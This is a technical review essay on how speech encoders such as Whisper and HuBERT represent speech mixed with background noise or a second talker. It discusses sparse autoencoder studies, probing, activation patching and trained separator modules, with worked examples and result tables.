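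Recording length could matter more. A feature that fired at random in 0.1% of frames would fire at least once in 14% of three-second clips and 78% of 30-second clips. That 64-point gap exceeds even the stricter audio-level margin. Aparin and colleagues give no clip lengths for the domain comparison, but in another of their tests, speech recordings averaged 1,499 frames and everyday sounds 149. If lengths differed as much in the domain comparison, some of the apparent specialisation would come from duration.

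### Clean speech against noisy speech

Only one of these experiments specifically involved speech with background noise. Aparin and colleagues compared 2,500 clean and 2,500 noisy speech recordings to find which features distinguish them. They cite work on speech enhancement as the source of the data, so the noisy recordings are probably speech with noise mixed in. They ran similar tests for gender, accent and emotion.

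They first ranked the features by Fisher score, which compares the gap between two classes' averages with the spread within each class. They then rebuilt the encoder's vectors using either only the top $k$ features or all the others, and trained a new logistic regression classifier on each version. The first version shows how many features are enough to tell the classes apart, and the second shows how many must be removed before a classifier can no longer do so.

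About 10 to 150 features were enough for the two-class tasks. Erasing the information took around 2,000 features, or a third of the dictionary. That figure is a summary across the tasks, so the number for noise alone may be lower.

These two numbers could differ even if noise had its own set of features. If 100 features fired only on noise and no others responded to it, ten might be enough to detect noise, and deleting all 100 would erase it. If erasing it takes 2,000, the information is probably present in many features that mainly respond to something else. A classifier can combine features that are almost useless individually. If a feature's average differs between clean and noisy recordings by a tenth of its standard deviation, that feature alone would classify 52% of recordings correctly, but 400 independent features like it would together classify 84% correctly.

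Speech features could easily supply such weak cues. If noise masks the ends of some consonants, features for those consonants will be slightly less active in noisy recordings. Deleting these features would remove information about the noise, but it would also damage the representation of the consonants. So the result fits better with many features carrying overlapping information about the noise than with a few dedicated noise features carrying all of it.

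That doesn't rule out a separable noise code, though. Noise comes in many forms, and a large number of the 2,000 features could be specific to it. Testing this would require deleting the noise features and measuring how well a probe still recognises phones. Aparin and colleagues did something similar for vowels, using recordings of five people saying letters. Deleting the 1,152 features most important for "A" nearly erased that letter, but the other vowels remained easy to recognise until over 27% of the dictionary was deleted. Aparin and colleagues don't report the equivalent test for noise and speech.

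The vowel experiment also shows how much the count depends on the classifier. Erasing a vowel took over 1,000 features when the logistic regression had no penalty on large weights, but 160 to 400 with a standard penalty. Aparin and colleagues prefer to omit the penalty because it can hide recoverable information, but they admit that the unpenalised classifiers were numerically unstable because there were more features than training examples. The noise test also used no penalty, though it had far more recordings.

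Some of the redundancy may come from the SAE itself. The average number of active features is fixed at 50, so when noise activates ten new features, ten others have to drop out somewhere. If those are weak speech features, their absence becomes a sign of noise, even if the encoder represents the speech exactly as before. The SAE also rescales every input vector to length 1, so adding background shrinks the speech part of the vector, as in the earlier example of Whisper's final normalisation. All the speech features then weaken together, which a classifier could also use as a cue.

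The classifier may also work without any frames in which speech and noise overlap, because only clean recordings have quiet pauses. For tests on whole recordings, Aparin and colleagues take each feature's maximum over time, so a feature that fires on the hum in a single pause could be enough to identify the whole recording as noisy. Repeating the test using only frames with speech would remove that shortcut, except for information that spreads from the pauses into neighbouring frames.

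### How much depends on the dictionary?

An SAE may find features that the encoder doesn't use. One check is to train a second SAE on the same vectors from a different random start and see whether the same features appear. Aparin and colleagues count two features as a match if both fire in more than half of the frames where at least one fires. This is fairly strict. For example, two features that each fire in 100 frames and share 60 of them score 60/140 = 0.43, so they don't match.

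The table gives the number of features, out of 6,144, with a match in the other dictionary.

| Dictionaries compared | Test audio | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, two random starts | audiobooks | 419 | 1,768 | 2,930 | 4,295 | 3,164 |
| HuBERT, two random starts | everyday sounds | 447 | 1,395 | 2,292 | 2,725 | 1,826 |
| HuBERT, two random starts | music | 363 | 1,517 | 2,537 | 3,390 | 2,267 |
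| HuBERT and Whisper | audiobooks | 50 | 95 | 65 | 125 | 180 |
| HuBERT and Whisper | everyday sounds | 25 | 25 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| HuBERT and Whisper | music | 44 | 29 | 15 | 10 | 6 |

Aparin and colleagues say that more than half of the features are consistent across random starts. For HuBERT on audiobooks, this is true of layers 10 and 12, but only 7% of features match in layer 1. In the last layer, the match falls from 51% on audiobooks to 30% on everyday sounds. Part of this drop is probably harmless, because a feature for a particular speech sound has few chances to fire, and therefore to match, on everyday sounds. But claims about individual background features still need evidence from more than one autoencoder.

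Very few features in Whisper correspond to features in HuBERT. In the last layer, 180 correspond on audiobooks and 13 on everyday sounds. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the models' different training data and objectives. Finding a siren feature in Whisper therefore gives little reason to expect one in HuBERT. The broad split between speech and everything else appears in both models, so it is better supported than any particular feature.

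Accurate classification is also weaker evidence for separate features than it may seem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B while forcing every feature direction to stay close to its random starting point. Raising the minimum cosine between each direction and its starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a turn of no more than 18 degrees, reduced the fraction of variance that the SAE explained from 0.785 to 0.691. But scores for classifying with a few features, and for editing the model through them, stayed largely the same. Aparin and colleagues compared their top-ranked features with randomly chosen features from the same trained dictionary, but not with a dictionary of nearly random directions, so it's unclear how much of their result with 10 to 150 features depends on what the SAE learned.

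Reconstructing the vectors accurately doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the right features either. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained SAEs on a model whose true features are known. The SAE's normalised error was only 0.038, but its feature directions had an average cosine of 0.465 with the true ones. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a vector, reached 0.709. According to the paper, this happens because an SAE can reconstruct vectors well using directions that are geometrically convenient but don't reflect how the model works.

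The small errors in an SAE's copies of a speech encoder's vectors may affect speech and background noise differently. Replacing Whisper's vectors with the copies barely changed the word error rate on clean audiobooks, from 5.1% to 5.2%. But on clips of background noise from the WHAM collection, it reduced the share that Whisper mistook for speech from 51% to 36%, before Aparin and colleagues had steered any features. They don't know why. The SAE may discard something about background noise that the decoder normally reacts to, in which case its dictionary describes the background incompletely.

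SAEs can also merge or split features for reasons unrelated to the encoder. If speech and music often occur together, a single "speech over music" entry needs only one active feature instead of two, so the sparsity constraint favors merging them. Sadov mentions one form of splitting, feature absorption, in which one entry fires in place of another on some inputs, leaving unexpected gaps in when the other fires. For example, a general music feature might stop firing whenever a piano feature fires, and then look less common in music than it should. Sadov also lists dependence on the training data as a limitation. A dictionary trained only on TIMIT would not be expected to include an entry for traffic, whether or not the encoder represents traffic separately.

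A sparse autoencoder trained only to reconstruct vectors may not divide information the way a researcher wants. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds a training objective that sends what somebody says and how they say it to different parts of the code. Someone could add a similar objective for speech and background. This would show that the information can be divided, but not that the original encoder already divided it.

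### Speech and sound together

The training data for *AudioSAE* contained few controlled mixtures. Aparin and colleagues added noise with 5% probability and music with 2.5% probability, at signal-to-noise ratios of 0 to 20 dB, so the added sound was never louder than the original recording. If they applied this equally to all kinds of audio, only about 3% of the training data was speech with an added background. Some of the source recordings already contained several sounds, but the dictionary had little opportunity to learn features specific to speech under loud noise.

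An SAE always approximates a vector as a sum of features from its dictionary, even if the speech encoder doesn't represent mixtures additively. The result for a mixture may therefore look like a list of speech features and sound features, with everything that doesn't fit left in the reconstruction error. Comparing that error with the errors for the mixture's two parts would be a useful check. A much larger error for the mixture would suggest that the speech encoder represents something about the combination that the dictionary can't express.

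Mariotte, Lebourdais and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to study how pretrained audio models represent singing techniques, which are differences within a voice rather than between a voice and other sounds. Peng, Chen and Hain (2026) trained autoencoders with several levels of sparsity on self-supervised speech representations and tested them on six tasks. One was speech enhancement, which starts from noisy speech, but the score measures how useful the whole code is and doesn't identify which features carry the noise. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* is more relevant because it audits the sparse features of seven frozen encoders under controlled corruptions. No published SAE study seems to have compared the active features frame by frame across a speech clip, a sound clip and their mixture.

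Aparin and colleagues have released their SAEs, which makes the comparison fairly easy to run, but the fixed number of active features would distort the results. Suppose that speech alone activates 50 features per frame and rain alone activates 50 different ones. The mixture can still activate only 50 on average, so at least half of the hundred must be missing, even if the encoder adds the two sounds perfectly. Someone comparing lists of active features would then mistake the SAE's limit for evidence that rain suppresses speech features.

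The strengths before the SAE selects the largest ones avoid this problem. They are $W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}$, a linear function of the encoder's vector $h$. If the vectors add, these strengths add as well, once one corrects for silence and leaves out the rescaling to length 1. For feature $j$, the departure from additivity is the remainder from the earlier test, read along the feature's row $w_j$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$:

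$$\delta_j = w_j \cdot \big(h(s+\alpha n) - h(s) - h(\alpha n) + h(0)\big).$$

A large negative value for an "m" feature during an "m" would mean that the background had weakened the encoding of that phone by more than a sum can explain. A large value for a siren feature in the same frame would mean that speech had changed the encoding of the siren. The released SAEs learned from rescaled vectors, so their features may fit the original vectors less well. One would also need to repeat the test with SAEs trained from several random starts.

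## What does added noise do to the features that carry speech?

If an encoder keeps speech in separate directions, adding traffic noise to a recording should leave the speech features about as active as before. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, a paper from the 2026 ICML workshop *Learning to Listen*, suggests that features can instead become inactive. In Whisper-S (presumably Whisper small), one of the paper's seven encoders, the vectors kept nearly the same direction under controlled corruptions of the input. But the features that a classifier relied on stopped firing, and the classifier's score fell further than it did for any other encoder.

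### How a stable vector can lose its features

These two findings are compatible because a feature can be a small part of a vector. Suppose a vector of length 1 has a component of length 0.1 that represents a consonant and is perpendicular to the rest of the vector. If noise removes that component, the remaining vector has length $\sqrt{1 - 0.1^2} = 0.995$, and its cosine with the original vector is also 0.995, even though the consonant's feature has dropped from 0.1 to zero.

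A constant component shared by all vectors can keep the cosine between clean and noisy vectors high even when noise removes many features. Suppose this component makes up 90% of a vector's squared length and 50 equally strong, perpendicular features share the rest. Losing half of the features lowers the cosine only to 0.975, and losing all 50 lowers it to 0.95. If the constant were subtracted first, losing half would lower the cosine to 0.71. A comparison of clean and noisy vectors should therefore subtract the average vector before measuring the angle.

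The sparse autoencoder (SAE) may also exaggerate the loss. If a feature needs a strength of 0.10 to fire and noise lowers it from 0.11 to 0.09, it will disappear from the SAE's output, although a later layer could still use the weakened signal. If the SAE limits the number of active features, as those of Aparin and colleagues do, noise features can also displace speech features that haven't weakened.

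It is also unclear how much the result concerns speech. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* studies encoders reused for many tasks, including those involving sound events, music, emotion in speech and transcription. The abstract doesn't give the size of Whisper-S's drop or name the labels or corruptions behind it. If the classifier was sorting sound events, the features that stopped activating may have had little to do with speech sounds, and Whisper could lose them and still transcribe well.

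The encoders also differed in how many features carry the evidence for a label. CLAP-HTSAT, a version of the audio-text model CLAP, concentrated it in about eight SAE features on average. The speech encoders spread it over larger sets of features, which more often responded to several unrelated things. Larger sets depend less on any single feature, but they aren't necessarily more robust to noise, because a loud noise can weaken hundreds of features at once instead of affecting each one independently.

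The paper also trained transcoders from each layer to the next. The best explained 99.8% of the variance, yet none of the transcoder features for Whisper-S responded to only one class. Across all layer transitions, the correlation between explained variance and responding to only one class was just 0.123. Explained variance has the same problem as cosine similarity, because a high score can still leave out a small component. The missing 0.2% is equivalent to a component of length 0.045 in a vector of length 1, which is large enough to hold a faint consonant.

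### The same utterance, clean and noisy

A large change in the vector can be as misleading as a small one. If background audio adds a component of length 1, perpendicular to all the speech features, to a speech vector of length 1, the cosine between the clean and noisy vectors drops to 0.71, but every speech feature keeps its value.

*Quieter Than the Room* makes this point for any linear readout of a vector $e$. If the readout computes $g(e) = w^{\top}e + b$ and noise changes the vector to $e'$, the score changes by

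$$g(e') - g(e) = w^{\top}(e' - e).$$

Only the part of the change along $w$ matters. This could explain why sounds added in pauses often moved the encoders' average vectors further than sounds added during speech, while causing fewer word errors. The paper doesn't measure the angle between the noise-induced changes and $w$, so this explanation is untested.

When sounds run through the whole recording, the distance the vector moves is more informative. Across seven sounds, the average rank correlation between this distance and the drop in performance on four tasks was 0.81 at 20 dB and 0.88 at 0 dB. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that Whisper's word error rate rises much more for some sounds than for others. But a sound that masks more of the speech tends to both move the vector further and cause more errors, so the correlation doesn't show that the speech features and the noise share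 directions.

Comparing the four tasks is more informative because they all used the same encoders and sounds. Noise at the recordings' estimated background level did little harm to speech recognition. For emotion recognition, the most damaging continuous sound at that level lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points on every encoder. Whether the sound coincided with speech also mattered less for emotion recognition than for speech recognition. At 20 dB, sounds placed in speech damaged emotion recognition more than sounds placed in pauses in only 28 of 49 combinations of sound and encoder. Perhaps noise moves vectors along directions that an emotion classifier uses and a word recogniser doesn't. However, the encoder's geometry may not be the whole explanation, because the emotion task also used its own recordings and a differently trained readout.

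These measurements come from the last layer. Comparing every layer could show whether an encoder gradually brings noisy speech back towards its clean version, as the noise-trained recogniser of Li and colleagues seemed to do. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) makes a similar layer-by-layer comparison between recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder that weakens control of the speech muscles, and synthetic versions of those recordings. In the 24-layer encoder of Qwen3-ASR, the cosine distance between the two was near zero at the input, peaked about 46% of the way up, and fell steadily through the top third. The phone error rate kept improving in the upper layers as the distance fell.

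Background sound could follow the same pattern in an encoder, disturbing the middle layers before much of the disturbance is cancelled near the top. But dysarthria changes pronunciation, so undoing its effects isn't the same as separating two sources. A large constant added to every vector in the upper layers could also account for part of the fall in distance.

Similar vectors can still differ in ways that a probe can detect. Glazer and colleagues used a probe to separate the easier and harder parts of an audiobook collection, and it was 58.4% accurate at layer 0 of Whisper-large-v3 and 90.0% accurate at layer 27. The two parts contain different speakers and sentences, so this doesn't measure the effect of adding noise to one utterance. It does show that distinctions between recording conditions can become easier to detect in a recogniser's deep layers.

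And what looks like a negligible difference at the end of the encoder may grow in the decoder. *Learning Noise-Invariant Representations for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018) tried to prevent this by training a recogniser on pairs of clean and noisy recordings, $x$ and $x'$. Its added penalty was

$$\sum_{l}\Big[\gamma\,\lVert \phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\rVert^2 - \lambda\cos\big(\phi_l(x),\phi_l(x')\big)\Big],$$

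where $\phi_l$ is the representation at layer $l$, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the weights of distance and direction. The sum runs from the end of the encoder through the decoder. This consistently worked slightly better than penalising only the encoder's output. The small gain suggests that most of the benefit comes from matching the encoder's vectors, but that a close match there doesn't settle what the decoder does with them.

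Recognisers may differ from networks that have to output clean audio. Amar, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models*, compared clean and noisy versions of 824 utterances at SNRs from −10 to 30 dB. In two of their three speech enhancers, deeper layers were more sensitive to noise. In one of these, MUSE, the sharpest changes came where shortcuts bring information back in from early layers. An untrained copy of MUSE had a nearly flat profile, so training produced the pattern. In the third, Demucs, sensitivity fell with depth. An enhancer may need late layers that respond strongly to noise so that it can work out what to remove, whereas a recogniser can leave the noise out of the transcript.

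### Following noise along its own directions

One can also look for directions that noise activates and speech doesn't, then measure how active they become in a mixture, instead of measuring the whole change. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SEE*, did this for three audio language models, which feed encoded sound to a language model. They ran clean spoken requests and pure noise through each model separately, averaged the vectors over time, and found the directions with the most energy in each set. They kept a noise direction only if its cosine with every main direction for clean requests was below 0.1.

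Zhang and colleagues' score is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along these noise directions, averaged over frames and the later layers. Clean audio scored 1.21 on the scale they report. The next table shows how the score changed with seven kinds of noise, four of which they had used to find the directions.

| Noise | Used to find the directions | 10 dB | 0 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
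| Machines | yes | 2.11 | 2.81 | 3.31 |
| Traffic | yes | 1.63 | 2.32 | 3.48 |
| Crowd | yes | 1.71 | 2.29 | 3.10 |
| White noise | yes | 1.77 | 2.05 | 2.44 |
| Wind | no | 1.40 | 1.55 | 1.92 |
| Animals | no | 1.46 | 1.54 | 1.80 |
| Shower | no | 1.50 | 1.54 | 1.59 |

The score rises with every kind of noise, so directions learned from isolated noise become more active in mixtures, as we would expect if some of the background had its own directions. But those directions don't transfer well. Shower noise at ten times the signal's power scores lower than white noise at a tenth of the signal's power. Either shower noise disturbs these models very little, or most of its effect lies outside the directions learned from the other noises.

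The 0.1 limit doesn't guarantee that the directions are free of speech either, because many small cosines can add up to a large overlap. Zhang and colleagues then subtracted the noise components during processing, and got 6.7% better accuracy than with existing denoisers. So removing these directions can help more than it harms, at least for noise similar to that used to find them.

The score also had correlations of −0.96 to −1.00 with how well the models performed relative to clean audio. These are less impressive than they look because louder noise raises the score and lowers performance, so almost any measure of noise would correlate strongly with failure across a range of SNRs. Ordinary denoising of the waveform sometimes raised the score and hurt performance, which is more informative than the correlations. Audio that sounds cleaner to a person may contain distortions that the model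 represents much as it does noise.

### Putting noise inside the model

Noise added to the audio can mask a consonant before the encoder processes it. Adding noise directly to the encoder's internal vectors avoids this masking. *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) added random numbers to the output of one wav2vec 2.0 layer at a time and measured the word error rate. Layers 6 to 8 were fairly sensitive compared with the others. The paper's interpretation is that these layers encode higher-level information such as meaning.

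Vectors differ in size from layer to layer, so the same added noise can be large relative to the vectors in one layer and tiny in another. The paper acknowledges this and also tried multiplicative noise, which made layer 11 stand out. The ranking of layers therefore depends on the kind of noise. Random noise is also a poor substitute for real background sound such as traffic, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given feature direction, whereas the direction of a background sound may overlap with it much more.

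Glazer and colleagues replaced parts of the computation instead, a method called activation patching. They ran Whisper-large-v3 on a sentence, and separately on white noise. During the sentence, they mixed the output of one component, such as an attention or feedforward block, with its output for the noise:

$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{sentence}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{noise}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the noise output replaces the original completely. The rest of the model runs as usual, so any change in the transcript must come from the patch.

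They applied this to 700 synthetic sentences in which one word was surprising but sounded like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 of them. Qwen2-Audio, which attaches a language model to a frozen copy of the same encoder, did so in 251. Disrupting the models often restored the word that the voice had actually said:

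| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before patching | 153 | 251 |
| Corrected by any patch | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Corrected by patching the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Corrected by patching the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder already contains information about which word fits the context, and that this information can override the sound. As evidence, they report that linear probes on the last encoder layer could tell which of two categories, such as fruits and clothing, a spoken word belonged to, with an average accuracy of 85.6%. If they are right, a noisy consonant could be misrecognized even when its features survive the noise, because the encoder's information about context also affects the result.

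However, the correction rates are probably weaker evidence than they appear. They seem to count a sentence as corrected if any of many patches worked, and Whisper's encoder has 64 attention and feedforward blocks to patch. If each patch independently had only a 3% chance of flipping the word, at least one would succeed in 86% of sentences. The experiment also patched only sentences that Whisper got wrong, so it doesn't show how many of the 547 sentences it got right would have been spoiled by the same patches. That comparison would show whether white noise specifically weakens the contextual guess or just makes the model's choice between two similar words unstable.

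Patching can nevertheless establish something that probing can't, namely that changing a component changes the output. Another experiment by Glazer and colleagues shows why this matters. They trained probes on the decoder's final state to tell speech from non-speech, concentrating on non-speech recordings that the model had transcribed as coherent words. The probes were 100% accurate from layer 10 to layer 28. The distinction was perfectly readable, but it hadn't stopped the model from writing the words. (The probes used the state at the end of the transcript, so some of what they detected may have come from the text itself.)

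Testing what background sound does to speech features would require patching activations from a clean recording into its noisy version. Glazer and colleagues did something close to this for repetition loops, in which Whisper writes the same words over and over, sometimes because of heavy noise. They inserted activations from clean, non-repetitive audio into one decoder layer's cross-attention, which draws on the encoder's output, and stopped 76% of the loops they tested.

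Inside the encoder, replacing every vector in a layer with its clean partner would be pointless, since everything after that layer would then run exactly as it does for clean speech. The patch should restore only the phone directions. With $P$ for the projection onto the phone subspace, it would be

$$\tilde h = h(s+\alpha n) + P\,\big(h(s) - h(s+\alpha n)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the loudness of the background, as in earlier formulas. If the speech directions are protected, the term in brackets has almost no component along them, so the patch changes little and any remaining errors come from elsewhere in the vector. If noise has damaged the phone features, restoring them should repair many of the errors, and restoring an equally large random subspace should repair far fewer. The reverse patch, which inserts only the noise's effect on the phone directions into a clean recording, should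 then cause similar errors. Neither version seems to have been published for Whisper or HuBERT.

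## Can a trained module split the mixed representation?

Linear probes and fixed subspaces can separate sounds only if the encoder stores them in a fairly simple way. A trained network can learn a more complicated split. If a small network can recover both sounds from only the encoder's vectors for a mixture, those vectors must still contain information about both, even if no linear split exists.

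For example, suppose a feature has strength $a$ in one voice and $b$ in another, and the encoder stores only $a+b$ and $ab$. No fixed weighted sum of these two numbers returns $a$. But if $a+b=4$ and $ab=3$, solving $t^2 - 4t + 3 = 0$ gives strengths of 3 and 1. This doesn't determine which voice has which strength, because swapping the voices would leave the stored numbers unchanged.

Recovering both sounds doesn't show that the encoder separates them, since the added network may do all the separating. Separators can work directly on audio, so success at an early layer may only mean that the encoder hasn't yet destroyed information that was in the recording.

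A second voice is probably the hardest background to separate, because the encoder must represent both voices with the same phonetic features. It must also link each voice's sounds over time.

### Two talkers in a frozen recogniser

Meng, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *A Sidecar Separator Can Convert a Single-Talker Speech Recognition System*, added a separator called the "Sidecar" to a recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0 and trained to transcribe one person at a time. They froze the recogniser and inserted the Sidecar between the second and third of its 12 transformer layers. The Sidecar has 8.7 million trainable parameters, or 8.4% of the combined system's total.

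It consists of stacked convolutions that combine information from increasingly distant frames. For each talker $k$, it produces a mask $m^{(k)}$, which contains one number for every coordinate of every frame's vector. With $h$ for the sequence of mixed vectors, the separated sequence is

$$\hat h^{(k)} = C_{\text{out}}\big(m^{(k)} \odot C_{\text{in}}(h)\big),$$

where $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ are small convolutional layers and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If a filtered frame is $(4, 2)$, masks of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ give the first talker $(4, 0)$ and the second $(0, 2)$. The frozen layers then process each talker's sequence separately and produce two transcripts.

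Nothing determines which output belongs to which talker, so Meng and colleagues compare the transcripts with the correct texts in both possible orders and train on the order with the smaller error. They tested the system on Libri2Mix, in which two audiobook recordings start together and the longer one completely covers the shorter one. It got 10.4% of the words wrong, compared with 14.5% for the best earlier system in the comparison, which separated the audio before transcribing it. The original recogniser gets 3.4% wrong on clean speech from one person. The Sidecar system recovered about 90% of the words in two unrelated sentences, which guessing from context can't explain, so the vectors after layer 2 must contain detailed information about both voices.

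Meng and colleagues also plotted the masks for three mixtures. Grouping coordinates with similar masks made the boundaries between talkers visible, which they interpret as different groups of coordinates capturing different speakers. The masks depend on the recording, and a coordinate can switch from one talker to the other between frames, so the plots aren't evidence of a fixed subspace for each voice. The plots also rescale each coordinate to make small differences visible, so they don't show how strongly the masks separate the voices.

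### How far into the encoder do both voices survive?

Moving the Sidecar deeper into the recogniser made it much less effective:

| Transformer layers before the Sidecar | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate on Libri2Mix | 13.0% | 11.9% | 10.4% | 12.7% | 16.9% | 30.3% | 57.1% | 62.7% |

If both people say the same number of words, a system that transcribes one perfectly and ignores the other has an error rate of 50%. The Sidecar's error rate is higher than that from layer 9 onwards.

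Meng and colleagues suggest that separation needs both phonetic detail and speaker information, and that the deeper layers remove the latter. This may be right, but moving the Sidecar also changes how much of the recogniser is left to process its output. When the Sidecar sits after layer 2, ten frozen layers can turn a roughly separated voice into letters. Only the final letter classifier follows layer 12, so a Sidecar placed there has to do nearly all of that work itself and could fail even if both voices were still recoverable.

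To distinguish these explanations, one could train a network to reconstruct each talker's clean layer-2 vectors from the mixture's layer-9 vectors, then pass the result through the frozen layers from layer 3 onwards. Low word error would show that layer 9 still contains information about both voices. If the error were high, that would be stronger evidence that information was lost than the original experiment provides, particularly if larger networks failed too.

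An encoder trained to ignore a second voice can still encode at least the presence of that voice. WavLM, an encoder similar to HuBERT, trains partly on overlapping voices and must predict labels for only the main one. *Investigating the Integration of Spatial Information in Foundation-Model-Based Speaker Diarization* (2026) combined the outputs of WavLM's layers and trained a two-layer network on them to tell whether zero, one or several people were speaking in each frame. The network detected overlap well from a single microphone. However, the information it used may have come from WavLM's early layers, and detecting a second voice is far easier than recovering its words.

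### The Sidecar in Whisper

In *Empowering Whisper as a Joint Multi-Talker and Target-Talker Speech Recognition System* (Meng, Kang and colleagues, 2024), the same group added a Sidecar to Whisper after its second encoder layer. They kept Whisper frozen and trained the Sidecar, along with four vectors that go into the decoder as a prompt.

A three-second sample of one person's voice, placed before the mixture, marks that person as the target. The Sidecar separates the whole recording, and a small classifier checks which output contains speech during the first three seconds. The classifier therefore doesn't need to recognise the voice, but the Sidecar must keep the person in the same output when the mixture begins. The table gives word error rates for audiobook mixtures in which all voices start together.

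| Frozen Whisper model | Trained share of parameters | All words, two talkers | All words, three talkers | Selected person, two talkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.5% | 9.4% | 26.8% | 11.8% |
| Medium | 1.7% | 6.6% | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| Large-v3 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 16.8% | 8.0% |

So Whisper's early layers also retain enough information to recover two voices. The extra prompt explains little of the result, because the large model's error rate was only 5.3% without it. Larger models may do better because they have more layers after the Sidecar and are better at transcribing a single voice, rather than because their first two layers preserve more information.

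The system was trained only on English mixtures, but the large version got 71% of the characters right on mixtures of two people speaking Mandarin. Brief training on Mandarin mixtures raised this to 82%. The Sidecar therefore learned something about separating voices that doesn't depend on English words, although it doesn't transfer perfectly to Mandarin.

### Telling Whisper whom to follow

An ordinary recogniser can fail on overlapping voices simply because nobody has specified which one is the foreground. According to *DiCoW*, unmodified Whisper has a word error rate of 66.1% on Libri2Mix, mainly because nothing tells it to leave one of the voices out. That number is weak evidence that its encoder mixes the voices together. Versions of Whisper for following one person supply the missing instruction in different ways:

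| System | What identifies the person | Which weights change | Word error rate on Libri2Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar with Whisper large-v3 | three-second voice sample | only the added parts | 8.0% |
| Prompt-tuned Whisper | vector summarising the person's voice | about 1% of the parameters | 12.0% |
| DiCoW | when each person speaks | all of Whisper | 4.4% |
| SE-DiCoW | speaking times and a voice sample | all of Whisper | 2.8% |

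The comparison is only approximate, because the systems differ in training data and scoring, and the last two received the correct speaking times. *Extending Whisper with prompt tuning to target-speaker ASR* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the prompt-tuned version, which is particularly relevant here because learned prompts leave most of the processing to Whisper's existing weights. Whisper can evidently learn to follow one voice with few new parameters, though this doesn't show which part of the model separates the voices.

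DiCoW uses diarization, which estimates who speaks when. For the selected person, it sorts every frame into silence, that person alone, others alone, or overlap. If the selected person is speaking with probability 0.9 and one other person with probability 0.5, the probability of overlap is 0.45, as is that of the selected person speaking alone. Before each encoder layer, DiCoW changes the frame's vector $z_t$ to

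$$\hat z_t = \sum_i p_{i,t}\,(W_i z_t + b_i),$$

where $p_{i,t}$ is the probability of category $i$ at frame $t$, and each category has its own matrix $W_i$ and vector $b_i$. (In practice, the researchers used only probabilities of 0 and 1.)

A much simpler version works nearly as well. In *Target Speaker ASR with Whisper*, Polok, Klement and colleagues (2024) added one learned vector per category before the first encoder layer and got an error rate of about 29% on difficult meeting recordings, compared with 26.7% for their best version. The vector labels the frame but doesn't describe the person's voice or remove the other voice, so the rest of the network has to separate them. But Polok and colleagues retrained the whole model, so the original encoder may not have separated the voices.

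Speaking times don't help much when two people talk throughout a recording, because both speakers then have almost identical labels. *DiCoW* reports that separate copies of the model can end up transcribing the same person. Letting the copies compare their encoder outputs reduced the error rate on Libri2Mix from 6.3% to 4.4%.

*SE-DiCoW* (Polok, Klement and colleagues, 2026) instead finds the part of a conversation where the selected person speaks most clearly and supplies it to every encoder layer as a voice sample. With three people talking at once, the error rate fell from 39.5% for the original DiCoW to 9.7%. Most of the improvement came from better training data and initialisation, which alone reduced the rate to 16.0%, and the rest came from the voice sample. With automatic diarization, the error rate was still 29.3%, partly because the diarization system can mark at most two people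 as speaking at once.

The sample didn't have to be clean, since the error rate was still only 9.9% when two other people spoke throughout it. Perhaps the encoder can use the voice that occurs in both the sample and the mixture, even when neither contains that voice alone.

*Asymmetric Classifier-Free Guidance for Target-Speaker ASR* (2026) runs the same adapted Whisper encoder on the same mixture with and without a voice sample as a cue. Since the audio is identical, any difference between the two sets of vectors must come from the cue. Comparing them layer by layer could show where the encoder starts to favor one voice.

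### Building a split into an audio codec

Some researchers build the separation into the encoder's training instead of adding it afterwards. *Cocktail HuBERT* (2023), for example, hides parts of a mixture and trains a HuBERT-type model to predict a separate sequence of labels for each voice. The most detailed example that separates speech from non-speech background sounds is an audio codec, which compresses a recording and then reconstructs it.

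*DeCodec* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies two learned linear projections to the codec's vectors, one for speech and one for background. A penalty on the inner product of the two outputs encourages them to be perpendicular. But perpendicular outputs need not correspond to speech and background, since a model could also satisfy the penalty by putting high frequencies in one and low frequencies in the other.

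They therefore add a second form of training. Given two mixtures, $s_1 + n_1$ and $s_2 + n_2$, the codec combines the speech part of the first with the background part of the second and must produce $s_1 + n_2$. If the speech part contains traces of $n_1$, they can leak into the output and increase the error. This training requires mixtures whose separate components are known.

Luo and colleagues measured the results as a signal-to-distortion ratio in decibels. At 0 dB, the error has as much power as the correct signal, and at −10 dB, it has ten times as much.

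| Training | Whole mixture | Speech alone | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular projections only | 8.9 dB | −1.9 dB | −13.2 dB |
| Swapping only | 6.7 dB | 3.0 dB | −10.7 dB |
| Both | 6.7 dB | 7.9 dB | 0.5 dB |
| Both, with guidance from HuBERT | 4.6 dB | 5.7 dB | −1.1 dB |

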